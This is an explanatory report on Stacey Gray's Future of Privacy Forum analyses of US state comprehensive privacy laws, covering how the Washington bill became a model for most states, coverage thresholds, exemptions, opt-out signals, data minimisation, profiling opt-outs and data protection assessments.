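# Stacey Gray's analysis of US state comprehensive privacy laws

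## Who is Stacey Gray, and what are state comprehensive privacy laws?

Stacey Gray is a lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that studies how companies and governments use personal data. In 2020 and 2021 she led FPF's analysis of privacy bills in Congress and the state legislatures. Other states were then starting to follow California, which in 2018 passed the first American comprehensive privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data across most of the economy. Congress has never passed such a law, but twenty-three states had one by November 2026.

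Only three states had a comprehensive privacy law when Gray testified to the Senate about data privacy in December 2021. Most of her writing on the subject is therefore about bills and first drafts, and how other states and Congress might respond to them.

### Career and writings

According to her Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) biography, Gray worked on privacy-related civil rights cases as a law clerk before graduating from Georgetown University's law school in 2015. At FPF, she first worked on tracking, writing white papers on how companies follow one person across several devices (2015, with FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky) and on devices with always-on microphones (2016).

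By January 2020 Gray was Senior Policy Counsel, and by late February she was Senior Counsel in charge of FPF's federal and state legislative analysis. In May 2022 she spoke to California's privacy regulator as Director of Legislative Research & Analysis. *Stacey Gray*, a profile page from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, lists a later title, Senior Director for U.S. Policy. Gray has since moved to artificial intelligence. In July 2026 FPF's biography listed her as Senior Director for its Center for Artificial Intelligence, still supporting its work on US consumer privacy. The center was new in mid-2024, when Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI* introduced Anne J. Flanagan as its head.

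Her work on state law starts with Washington State. On January 13, 2020, the day a state senator introduced that year's Washington Privacy Act, Sanderson, Ringrose and Gray (2020), in *It’s Raining Privacy Bills*, summarised it along with nine other privacy bills. A month later Gray, Sanderson and Ringrose (2020), in *A New U.S. Model for Privacy?*, set the bill beside Californian and European law in a series of charts. On February 25 Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna, in *Close to the Finish Line*, made the case for passing it; Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna led FPF's work on European law. In March Gray sent comments to California's attorney general on that state's act. Virginia came next, in February 2021, with Gray, Sanderson and Adams, in *Emerging Patchwork or Laboratories of Democracy?*

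The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) archive of Gray's work also includes two 2021 posts on how a federal law should treat state laws, although the first, FPF's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, credits its survey of statutes to "FPF staff". In March 2021, Gray discussed the prospects for a federal law on a podcast from the cybersecurity site The Security Ledger (2021). Gray (2021) spoke only for herself in her December 7 Senate testimony on data brokers, *Written Testimony of Stacey Gray*.

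There is less on record from Gray about state law after 2021. The most substantial item is her remarks to the California Privacy Protection Agency in May 2022, which the Future of Privacy Forum summarised. The agency was about to write rules on "purpose limitation", the principle that a company should not collect data for one reason and then use it for another. Gray valued the principle because it protects people without relying only on their consent. She asked the agency to read the ban on "incompatible" new uses strictly, so that it would cover any use an average person would not expect. Her examples were invasive profiling unrelated to the product, the training of high-risk systems such as facial recognition, and voluntary sharing with the police. She said scientific or archival research in the public interest should count as compatible if it had suitable safeguards.

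Gray's archive also includes a framework for judging new advertising technologies and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)'s *Survey of Current Universal Opt-Out Mechanisms* (2024), for which staff installed and tested eight privacy tools in 2023. The archive appears to contain no analysis of a state AI bill, despite Gray's present job, and it has little on the privacy laws that states have passed since 2022. Colleagues did most of the work on those laws, especially Keir Lamont, who directed FPF's US legislation work in 2023, and Tatiana Rice, who leads the legislation team now. Their reports are good evidence of what the laws contain, but they are not statements of Gray's opinions.

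### The Future of Privacy Forum

Gray told the Senate that FPF helps policymakers, privacy professionals, academics and advocates "find consensus around responsible business practices for emerging technology". In a January 2024 slide deck, *Universal Opt-Out Mechanisms in state privacy laws*, Lamont described FPF as bringing companies together with academics, civil society and government officials. FPF lists its financial and institutional backers, which it calls supporters, on its website. Gray's testimony doesn't name any of them, but in a footnote she pointed to that list and to the Advisory Board, and stated that her views were not theirs.

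The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) states that it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills". But in the 2020 comparison, Gray and colleagues reported FPF's public comment that the Washington bill would be "a significant achievement for US privacy legislation". In another piece, Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna asked whether legislators with doubts about the bill were "letting the perfect be the enemy of the good". Neither piece is a formal endorsement, but a legislator reading them would have known that the writers leaned towards supporting the bill. FPF is not neutral on the larger goal of a comprehensive US privacy law. Its earlier biography of Gray described her team as building consensus towards one.

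### What makes a privacy law comprehensive

American privacy law developed sector by sector. Congress passed separate statutes for health records (HIPAA), financial institutions (GLBA), children's data online (COPPA), and video rental records. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair and deceptive" business practices of any kind. The sectoral laws leave gaps. HIPAA covers a hospital's records, for instance, but generally not the same diagnosis typed into an ordinary shopping site. Lamont (2023), in *The U.S. State Privacy Landscape*, noted that the United States was the only G20 country without a comprehensive national law.

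States also have hundreds of sectoral privacy laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Preemption through the Lens of Existing State Privacy Laws* sorted them into types, with examples ranging from library records to drones. States can have these laws because federal privacy statutes often leave them free to add their own standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explained.

Lamont defines a comprehensive law as one that is neutral between industries and technologies and governs the "collection, use, and transfer of personal consumer data throughout the economy". Such a law also combines rights for individuals, duties for companies, extra protection for some kinds of data, and an enforcer. California's long-standing rule that commercial websites must post a privacy policy applies to nearly every business, but it isn't comprehensive because it imposes only that one duty.

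The laws cover less than the word "comprehensive" suggests, and Lamont put it in quotation marks. Gray and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Virginia's bill covered any information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. But it excluded government bodies, nonprofits, employees' data, and entire institutions already covered by the federal health and finance statutes. It applied only to businesses that handled the data of at least 100,000 Virginians a year, or at least 25,000 if they earned more than half their revenue from selling data.

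Most of the state laws divide responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A shop that collects its customers' addresses for advertising is a controller, and the cloud company that stores the list is its processor. Under the Virginia bill, the controller had to publish a privacy notice, answer people's requests and assess risks. The processor had to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data confidential and bind its own subcontractors by contract to the same terms. Because the roles are divided this way, people know whom to ask. A customer who wants the shop's record deleted asks the shop, which must then make sure the cloud company complies.

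Consent can be opt-out, where a company may use data until the person objects, or opt-in, where it must wait until the person agrees. Since most people never change a default, the choice between the two often determines what happens to the data. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove explains in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) that nearly all the state laws let companies decide how to use data as long as they give notice, and then allow individuals to opt out of certain uses. People can usually opt out of the sale of their data, targeted advertising and profiling, which means automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person.

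Opt-in is the usual rule for sensitive data. Virginia's list is typical:

- data that reveals race or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status
- genetic or biometric data that a company uses to identify someone
- data from a known child, meaning one under 13
- precise location

States define sensitive data differently. The Washington bill protected a health "condition" as well as a diagnosis, which could cover people who have never seen a doctor about their illness. It also counted location data as sensitive if the data placed a person within 1,750 feet.

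### The Californian and European yardsticks

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 originally applied to for-profit businesses with over $25 million in annual revenue, data on at least 50,000 consumers, or at least half their revenue from selling data. It gave Californians the right to see their data, delete it, obtain a portable copy and opt out of its sale. The attorney general enforced it, and individuals could sue only over data breaches. Gray and colleagues recorded privacy advocates' complaints that the law left most of the work to consumers and put few limits on collection. In November 2020 California's voters approved an expansion, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which took effect in 2023. It added a right to correct data, extended the opt-out to targeted advertising that involves no sale, required companies to keep their use of data proportionate to its purpose,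 and created the agency that Gray addressed in 2022. It also gave people a right to limit certain uses of sensitive data. This right is weaker than the opt-in that Gray's February 2020 chart had recorded for the ballot initiative, and the 2021 article on Virginia correctly described it as an opt-out.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, prohibits organisations from processing personal data unless they have one of six lawful bases, such as consent, the performance of a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Gray and colleagues observed that American laws mostly do not restrict collection, but limit how data is then sold, shared and used. The GDPR also applies much more broadly, because it binds governments, charities and employers, has no general size threshold, and covers foreign organisations that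 offer goods or services to people in the EU. Each member state has a data protection authority, fines can reach 4% of global revenue, and individuals can go to court. European companies had time to get used to such rules because, as Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna point out, an earlier directive had bound them since 1995.

Gray and her co-authors called the GDPR the "gold standard" and asked how closely each bill matched it. This is a reasonable way to compare texts, but it assumes that a good law resembles the GDPR. The charts also mostly record only a yes or no, which can hide important differences. For example, all five laws and bills in the 2020 comparison get a "Y" for enforcement by a public body, although a state attorney general with many other duties is a very different enforcer from a dedicated European regulator. The writers acknowledge such differences in the commentary around the charts,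 which is a better guide to their views.

### Which states have laws, and why totals differ

| Year | States that enacted a comprehensive law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 12 |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 19 |
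| 2025 | None | 19 |
| 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont | 23 |

The total of nineteen laws at the end of 2024 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape* (2025). The count of four for 2026 comes from Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a press release from a trade association of technology companies. The empty row for 2025 is a little misleading, since nine states amended their existing laws that year. By September 2026, more than half of the twenty-three states had amended theirs, so a description of any one state's law can go out of date quickly.

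Other publications give different totals, most often because of Florida. Its Digital Bill of Rights of 2023 resembles the other laws in form, but most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Lamont listed Florida with a question mark and gave a total of twelve "depending on how you count". When Texas passed its bill a few weeks after Florida, the Future of Privacy Forum said Texas could become the tenth state with such a law, which is correct only if Florida is excluded.

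Timing explains other differences. In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compared 21 broad state laws (ITIF, 2026). The foundation may have counted before the last of that year's laws were enacted, though a list that included Florida and fewer of the new laws would also come to 21. Some tallies include bills that still await a governor's signature, as Lamont's did with Delaware in August 2023. A count of statutes will also be higher than a count of states, because California's 2020 expansion has its own name. Gray's testimony, for example, cites four acts for the three states that had passed laws by the end of 2021.

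## Which law did Gray see as a model for other states, and did they follow it?

In February 2020, Gray and her co-authors wrote that, until Congress acted, the Washington Privacy Act could be "a useful regulatory model for other states and for Congress". Washington's legislature considered the bill several times and never passed it, but nearly every state that has passed a comprehensive privacy law since February 2020 has used its structure. Most of those laws exempt organisations that the Washington bill would have covered, and some add protections that it lacked.

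### The 2020 comparison

Gray and colleagues compared the GDPR, the CCPA, the California ballot initiative that later expanded the CCPA, and the 2019 and 2020 versions of the Washington bill. Their charts cover who must comply, definitions, pseudonymous data, individual rights, companies' duties, facial recognition, and preemption and enforcement.

They found that the 2020 bill went beyond the CCPA in several ways. It gave people a right to correct their data, and let them opt out of targeted advertising and profiling as well as sales. Companies needed opt-in consent for sensitive data, had to assess the risks of some uses of data, and had to offer an internal appeal when they refused a request. But the bill fell short of the GDPR, mainly because companies could still collect data without first having a lawful basis. Its limits on collection and reuse were also weaker, it did not cover government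 bodies, and it gave individuals no right to sue.

The bill had changed a lot in a year. Under the 2019 version, a shop could treat a conspicuous sign as its customers' consent to facial recognition. The 2020 version required opt-in consent before a company enrolled anyone's face, with narrow exceptions, and made companies open their systems to outside auditing. It also added the right to opt out of the sale of personal data.

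In their comparison, Gray and colleagues oversimplified by writing that the Washington bill had a "significantly broader scope" than the CCPA because it covered nonprofits and some organisations that did no business in the state. The CCPA covered any business with more than $25 million in annual revenue, however few consumers' data it held. A manufacturer with $30 million in revenue and 5,000 customers would have fallen under the CCPA but not the Washington bill.

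### Virginia's narrower version

When Gray and colleagues analysed Virginia's bill in February 2021, the House had passed its version 89 to 9 and the Senate 36 to 0. They found it similar in structure to that year's Washington bill but narrower in scope, because it exempted nonprofits and every organisation subject to HIPAA or GLBA. It also had a wider exemption for public information, which included anything a business reasonably believed a person had lawfully made public through widely distributed media. It lacked Washington's ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that trick people into giving consent.

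The article also sorted other states' bills by approach. Minnesota's bill shared the framework of Washington's and Virginia's. Bills in Michigan, Connecticut and New York were closer to the CCPA and relied on people to opt out of data sales. Oklahoma's would have required companies to get opt-in consent before selling data.

Those differences did not last. Minnesota passed a law on the Washington model in 2024, as its early bill suggested it might. But Connecticut also chose that model in 2022, and Oklahoma in 2026. Michigan and New York still have no comprehensive law.

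### How many states followed

In *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2024), Jordan Francis, one of Gray's colleagues at FPF, counted eighteen of the nineteen state laws as versions of the Washington framework. Those eighteen laws covered about 106 million people, while California's, the only exception, covered 39 million. When lobbyists or legislators speak of a "Virginia model" or a "Connecticut model", they mean different versions of this framework.

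Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the laws that four states passed in 2026 as largely "Virginia-style". With those four, twenty-two of the twenty-three state laws would follow Virginia's model. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also describes most states as converging on a common model, and Solove finds more similarities than differences among the laws.

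Francis (2025) qualifies this in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, writing that the framework is "becoming increasingly fragmented" as states add rights and duties every year. The two findings are compatible because a company can expect the same roles, rights and vocabulary in almost every state but still has to check whether each law applies to it and what that law forbids.

### Which companies the laws cover

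Virginia's law and the Washington bill used the same two tests: data on 100,000 residents, or data on 25,000 if selling data brings in more than half of revenue.

Suppose Firm A has data on 30,000 Virginians and earns 60% of its revenue from selling data, while Firm B has data on 80,000 Virginians and earns 10% of its revenue that way. Both fall short of 100,000. The law still covers Firm A, despite its smaller database, because it meets both parts of the second test. Firm B is not covered because it earns too little from selling data to meet that test.

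The original CCPA would have covered both firms because meeting any one of its tests was enough. Firm A would have qualified on its share of revenue and Firm B on its number of consumers. The table applies several states' tests to both firms, assuming each firm holds data on the same number of residents in every state.

| Law | A company must meet one of these tests | Firm A (30,000 people, 60%) | Firm B (80,000 people, 10%) |
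|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 100,000 residents; or 25,000 and over half of revenue from sales of data | Covered | Not covered |
| California, 2018 | Over $25 million revenue; 50,000 consumers; or half of revenue from sales of data | Covered | Covered |
| California, after the 2020 expansion | Over $25 million revenue; 100,000 consumers; or half of revenue from selling or sharing data | Covered | Covered only if revenue exceeds $25 million |
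| Oklahoma | Same as Virginia | Covered | Not covered |
| Louisiana | Over $25 million revenue; 75,000 consumers; or half of revenue from sales of data | Covered | Covered |
| Alabama | Over 25,000 residents; or over a quarter of revenue from sales of data | Covered | Covered |
| Delaware, from 2027 | 10,000 residents; or 5,000 and over 20% of revenue from sales of data | Covered | Covered |

The figures for Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama come from Morgan Lewis, and Delaware's come from *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley. Alabama also exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees, but only if they do not sell personal data, so neither business could use it.

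A lower threshold is not always stricter, because state populations differ so much. Francis calculated that Virginia's threshold of 100,000 residents is 1.1% of its population, while the 50,000 in Montana's original law was 4.4%. Delaware's new threshold of 10,000 is just under 1% of its residents, close to Virginia's share.

Texas and Nebraska dropped numerical thresholds. They cover businesses of any kind except those the US Small Business Administration defines as small, typically those with fewer than 500 employees. In Texas, even small businesses need consent before selling sensitive data.

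### Exempt organisations

States can deal with overlapping federal laws in two ways. A data-level exemption covers only the information that the federal law already protects, while an entity-level exemption covers the whole organisation, including data that the federal law does not reach. The Washington bill did not exempt all organisations covered by HIPAA or GLBA, but Virginia's did, and most states followed Virginia.

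Francis reports that fourteen of the nineteen states had entity-level exemptions for financial institutions under GLBA by the end of 2025. Some states had begun to move away from these exemptions, partly because of complaints that car dealers with a financing arm were claiming them for their entire business. The shift was stronger for health, where six of the last nine laws in that period exempted only HIPAA data. Francis thinks this was probably a response to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion. However, Morgan Lewis reports that all four of the 2026 laws exempt both HIPAA and GLBA organisations.

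States are similarly split on whether to cover nonprofits. In 2021 Colorado became the first state to cover them, as Gray's co-author Pollyanna Sanderson noted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Privacy Act Passes Legislature*. Twelve of the nineteen states still had broad exemptions for them at the end of 2025. Of the 2026 laws, Vermont's covers most nonprofits, Alabama's exempts those with fewer than 100 employees, and Louisiana's and Oklahoma's generally exempt them all.

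On exemptions, then, the typical state law is weaker than the bill that Gray and her co-authors recommended in 2020.

### Individual rights and pseudonymous data

People in almost all these states can see their data, correct it, delete it and obtain a portable copy. Utah added the right to correct data only in 2025. A company that deletes a record may later buy it again from a data broker. Most states therefore let a company that obtained the data from someone else either delete it, keeping just enough information to make sure it stays deleted, or keep it and use it only for purposes the law exempts. Delaware and New Jersey require the company to delete the data.

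The laws also leave companies considerable freedom to use data. Virginia's bill let them keep using it for internal research to improve their products and for internal operations that customers could reasonably expect. Francis counts such provisions among the broadest exceptions in the state laws.

The Washington bill gave people fewer rights over pseudonymous data, which cannot be tied to a specific person without additional information that the company keeps separately. Gray and colleagues gave the example of a medical research file in which "John Doe" becomes "5L7T LX619Z". People had no right to see, correct or delete such data, but could still opt out of its sale and of its use for profiling or targeted advertising. Virginia adopted the same approach and also exempted pseudonymous data from the right to portability.

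The reason is that when someone asks for their record, the company must first work out which code belongs to that person and then check that the request is genuine. This might require it to identify people it had deliberately kept anonymous. Gray and colleagues added that lighter duties give companies a reason to store data in a less identifiable form. The GDPR has a similar rule, although people can regain their rights by supplying the information needed to identify them.

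The compromise depends on keeping the opt-outs, because online advertisers mostly track people through pseudonymous codes, such as a phone's advertising identifier. Tennessee and Rhode Island extended the exemption to the opt-outs too. Francis warns that this could undermine the right to refuse targeted advertising and let companies sell pseudonymous data to buyers who can re-identify it.

### Universal opt-out signals

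A right to opt out is of little use if people have to exercise it on every website separately. A universal opt-out signal automates the request. The user switches on a setting once, and the browser sends the signal to each site, which must treat it as an opt-out from the sale of data and, in many states, from targeted advertising.

In 2021, Gray and colleagues noted that California's attorney general already required companies to honour such signals, but that Washington and Virginia had no similar rule. Colorado then wrote one into its law. By December 2025, according to Francis, twelve of the nineteen states required companies to recognise the signals. The exceptions were Virginia, Utah, Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Kentucky and Rhode Island. The requirement, which came from California, is the most widespread addition to the Washington framework.

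### Limits on collection

Data minimisation means collecting no more data than a purpose requires, but the states disagree about who chooses the purpose. The Washington bill and most of the laws that followed it allow a company to collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. Francis calls this a procedural rule because it depends on disclosure and consent and does not restrict the purpose itself.

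Maryland broke with this approach in 2024. Its law lets a company collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service that the person has requested. For sensitive data, the standard is "strictly necessary", and selling such data is illegal. If a recipe app copies its users' contact lists for advertising, the usual rule lets the app's owner make that purpose legitimate by stating it in the privacy notice. A notice is not enough in Maryland, because the app doesn't need users' contacts to show them recipes.

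The effect of Maryland's rule is uncertain. Francis wrote in December 2025 that nobody had yet enforced it, and that it was unclear whether a company could call data sales "necessary" to its service or use consent to get around the limit. California takes a middle position, with regulators considering both what consumers would reasonably expect and what the company disclosed.

Vermont's 2026 law requires collection to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes of the processing, which Morgan Lewis calls a heightened standard. Connecticut adopted the same phrase in 2025, and Francis thought it could have minimal effect there because companies would still define the purposes. Vermont's wording may have the same weakness.

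### Health data and teenagers

Many later states followed the Washington bill in protecting health conditions as well as diagnoses, and some went further. In 2023 Connecticut added rules on "consumer health data" that apply even to nonprofits and small businesses that its privacy law otherwise doesn't cover. They prohibit selling this data without consent. They also prohibit using a virtual boundary, or geofence, to detect phones within 1,750 feet of mental, reproductive or sexual health facilities. Maryland and Vermont have similar rules.

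Virginia's special protection for children ended at age 13. New Jersey now requires opt-in consent from 13- to 16-year-olds for targeted advertising, sales of their data and profiling used in significant decisions. Delaware requires consent for targeted advertising and data sales up to age 18. Maryland bans both practices for everyone under 18, and Connecticut voted in 2025 to do the same.

### Did industry lobbying spread the model?

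In a 2025 scorecard of the state laws, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, attribute the model's success to industry lobbying. They argue that lobbyists for companies including Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft pressed Washington to weaken its bill in 2019. They say an Amazon lobbyist then gave Virginia's bill to its sponsor, and industry groups urged other states to copy the resulting law. More recently, lobbyists have promoted Connecticut's slightly stronger version, particularly in Democratic states.

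Much of the evidence comes from journalists and legislators. The news site The Markup identified 445 lobbyists and firms representing large technology companies and industry groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's law, testified that a coalition whose members include Amazon and Meta had marked up her bill to resemble Virginia's or Delaware's. Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield recalled that everyone recommended Virginia's law but that "no one could explain why Virginia was the model".

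This is strong evidence of a coordinated campaign, but it does not prove that lobbying decided the outcome in each state. Francis offers another explanation, that California's law was hard to copy because a ballot initiative, amendments and new regulations kept changing it. In a footnote he accepts lobbying as "another possible contributing factor". Both explanations could be true, since lobbyists could have supplied a stable text to legislators who wanted one.

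The Washington lobbying that the groups describe also took place in 2019, before the bill gained many of the protections that Gray and her co-authors praised. Virginia's exemptions fit the groups' account better, because they covered whole classes of organisations that the Washington bill would have regulated.

Virginia received an F on the scorecard, with 11 points, and California came first with a B+ and 69. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that Washington's bill went further than California's law, because California's voters strengthened their law later that year and the two analyses used different standards. Gray and her co-authors took the GDPR as their ideal, while EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave great weight to strict minimisation and a private right of action.

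Industry groups reply that similar laws are easier to follow. TechNet, a trade association, told a Minnesota legislator in 2024 that each new concept or definition could confuse consumers and raise compliance costs. Jones reported the same concern about costs from another trade association in November 2026. The costs are real and favor uniform laws, but the laws would have been just as uniform if every state had copied Maryland's stronger one.

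The laws of 2026 vary in strictness. EPIC complains in *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) that the new laws in those states mirror Virginia's. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* (2026), written for businesses, similarly finds that where the two laws differ from earlier ones, they mostly reduce or remove obligations. Delaware, however, banned the sale of sensitive data unless it is "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested, despite the advertising industry's objections, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026).

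California and Virginia no longer fit their old reputations neatly either. California's governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Virginia moved to prohibit the sale of precise location data, as Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) noted.

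## How do profiling opt-outs and data protection assessments work?

Laws based on the Washington model let people opt out of certain kinds of profiling. They also require companies to weigh the benefits and risks of their riskier uses of personal data in a written data protection assessment. Both mechanisms were new to American privacy law when Gray and her co-authors described them in 2020 and 2021. Several states have since added a right to challenge an automated decision after a company has made it.

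### The profiling opt-out

Virginia's bill defined profiling broadly. Gray and colleagues reported that the term covered any automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict someone's economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A bank that predicts which customers will miss a payment is profiling them, and so is a streaming service that predicts what a subscriber will want to watch.

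The right to opt out is much narrower than the definition, covering only profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects" for the person. Sanderson and colleagues write that in the January 2020 Washington bill, these effects included the denial of loans and other financial services, housing, insurance, enrolment in education, job opportunities and health care. Francis finds that later laws typically add criminal justice and access to essential goods or services. The bank's customer can therefore opt out if the prediction helps the bank decide on a loan, but the subscriber cannot use this right to stop the recommendations.

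The Washington bill gave companies 45 to 90 days to act on a request and required them to do so free of charge up to twice a year. If someone appealed a refusal, the company had to send the appeal and its outcome to the attorney general, provided the person agreed. The right covered pseudonymous data.

It is less clear what a company must do for someone who has opted out. The natural substitute is a decision by an employee who does not see the score. Virginia's bill prohibited companies from denying service or charging more because a person had exercised a privacy right. But it also preserved companies' ability to provide a service the person had requested, and a lender could argue that it cannot offer a loan without some automated check.

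The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with such effects if it is based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

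Article 22 protects people more than Virginia's opt-out in one respect, because the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. Virginians have to find out about the profiling and then opt out. But Article 22 does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision, while Virginia's wording can also cover a score that a loan officer consults before deciding.

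### Data protection assessments

Gray and colleagues listed five activities that would require an assessment under Virginia's bill:

- processing sensitive data
- targeted advertising
- selling personal data
- profiling that creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of certain harms
- any other processing that presents a heightened risk of harm

The harms that made profiling a trigger for a data protection assessment were unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial, physical or reputational injury, an offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs, and other substantial injury. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race.

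Companies must assess profiling that poses certain risks, but whether people have a right to opt out depends on the type of decision the profiling is used for. For example, a dating app that infers which users are having affairs may have to assess the risk to their reputations, even though it makes no significant decision about them. Those users would have no right to opt out of the profiling unless the company also sold the data or used it for targeted advertising.

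Francis describes the assessment in most state laws as a balancing test. The company weighs the benefits of the processing to itself, the individual and others against the risks to the individual that remain after any safeguards. Virginia's attorney general could obtain an assessment through a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents.

The January 2020 Washington bill went further. It required an assessment for all processing of personal data, including pseudonymous data, and a new one whenever a change materially increased the risk. If an assessment showed that the risks to consumers were substantial and outweighed the other interests, the company could go ahead only with consumers' consent, unless an exemption applied, such as those for research and preventing fraud.

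Sanderson and colleagues contrasted the first of these requirements with the GDPR, which they said requires assessments only in certain cases, such as profiling that leads to significant automated decisions. This understates the GDPR's requirement, which covers any processing likely to create a high risk and lists some high-risk cases as examples.

The consent rule seems to have disappeared from the laws that states enacted. Gray and colleagues did not mention one in Virginia's bill, and Francis describes the typical duty as carrying out and documenting the balancing test. California comes closest to the Washington rule. Its 2020 ballot initiative directed the state's regulator to write assessment rules aimed at restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. Elsewhere, a company that concludes its profiling does more harm than good has created evidence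 against itself, but the assessment provisions alone generally do not require it to stop.

### Example: a landlord that scores applicants

Suppose a landlord has data on 150,000 Virginians, enough for the state's privacy law to apply. Its software compares each rental application with the landlord's own records of past tenants and predicts whether the applicant will pay on time.

The software is profiling applicants when it scores how reliable they are likely to be. Whether to rent someone a home is a housing decision, so applicants can opt out. They can opt out even if a manager reads the score and makes the final choice, because the score still contributes to the decision.

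The landlord must also carry out an assessment, whether or not anyone opts out, if it can reasonably foresee one of the listed harms, and it probably can. If most of its past evictions were in Black neighbourhoods, a score based partly on applicants' previous addresses could have an unlawful disparate impact. If its application form asks about immigration status, the landlord is also processing sensitive data, which requires the applicant's consent and is a separate reason for an assessment.

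Virginia's bill does not cover the score if the landlord buys it from a credit reporting agency, because the bill exempted information governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks. An applicant therefore cannot use the state opt-out to refuse the agency's score, and the landlord does not have to assess its use of that score under the state law. Federal law requires the landlord to tell rejected applicants that a report contributed to the decision, and lets them dispute errors in the report. If the landlord combines the agency's score with its own prediction, the state law presumably still covers the prediction.

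Virginia's rules also don't cover an employer that scores job applicants, because the bill protected people acting in an "individual or household context", not as employees or job applicants. This is odd, because the opt-out is supposed to cover decisions about job opportunities. Francis considers it unclear how far these rights apply to employment in any state except California, whose privacy law covers employees' data.

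Washington legislators introduced a separate bill on the same day as the 2020 privacy bill that would have required employers to tell applicants about the use of AI in hiring decisions and get their consent.

### EFF's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised both mechanisms in early 2020, after Washington's Senate passed the privacy bill. It objected that companies could keep their assessments confidential and so advertise their commitment to privacy "without ever having to show their work". It also argued that the profiling opt-out was too narrow, since companies profile people for many purposes that do not involve a significant decision. EFF wanted people to be able to refuse any secondary use of their data.

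One reason to keep assessments confidential is that a company that has to publish its assessment may leave out the most serious risks. The GDPR does not require publication either, but it does require a company that cannot reduce a high risk to consult its regulator before it starts processing. In Virginia, the attorney general sees an assessment only after demanding it, so the requirement may have little effect on companies that do not expect to be investigated.

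EFF's second objection is harder to answer. Limiting the opt-out to significant decisions spares companies from handling opt-outs for trivial predictions, but it also excludes intrusive predictions, such as those about the dating app's users.

In their 2021 article on Virginia, Gray and colleagues wrote that the bill probably went further than California's law, but they did not respond to either objection or say whether the bill's opt-out and assessments went far enough. Gray's 2022 remarks to California's privacy agency were closer to EFF's position, because the limit on invasive profiling that Gray supported there would apply even if the profiling led to no significant decision and the consumer had not opted out.

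### How much human involvement is enough?

Some states, including Connecticut in its original law, narrowed the opt-out further by applying it only to "solely automated" decisions. Francis points out that how little a person must contribute for a decision to count as solely automated is debatable, and the uncertainty could affect whether companies involve a person at all. A company might try to avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve every score without really considering it.

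Colorado's privacy regulations address this problem by distinguishing three levels of automation. In solely automated processing, nobody reviews the result. In human reviewed processing, someone looks at it but does not give it meaningful consideration. In human involved processing, someone meaningfully considers the data or the result and has the authority to change the outcome. A company must honour an opt-out at the first two levels, but can refuse one at the third if it explains how the decision is made. The landlord therefore could not avoid honouring the opt-out by having a manager click "approve" on every score.

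Connecticut removed its limit in 2025. Francis and Kim (2025) explain in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* that the opt-out now covers "any automated decision" with significant effects, including one made on the company's behalf. They think this probably extends the right to intermediate decisions, such as screening out some applicants before a manager chooses among the rest.

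### The right to contest a decision

An opt-out mainly helps people who learn about the profiling in time. Someone who needs a home next week may not read the landlord's privacy notice, and a landlord with 45 days to answer a request could rent the home to someone else before answering. A right to contest the decision is more useful to that person, although it applies only after the company has used the score.

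In 2024, Minnesota became the first state to include a right to question profiling results in a comprehensive privacy law, which took effect in July 2025. If a company profiles someone to make a significant decision, that person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, the company must also explain what the person could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future. If the decision relied on inaccurate data, the person can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

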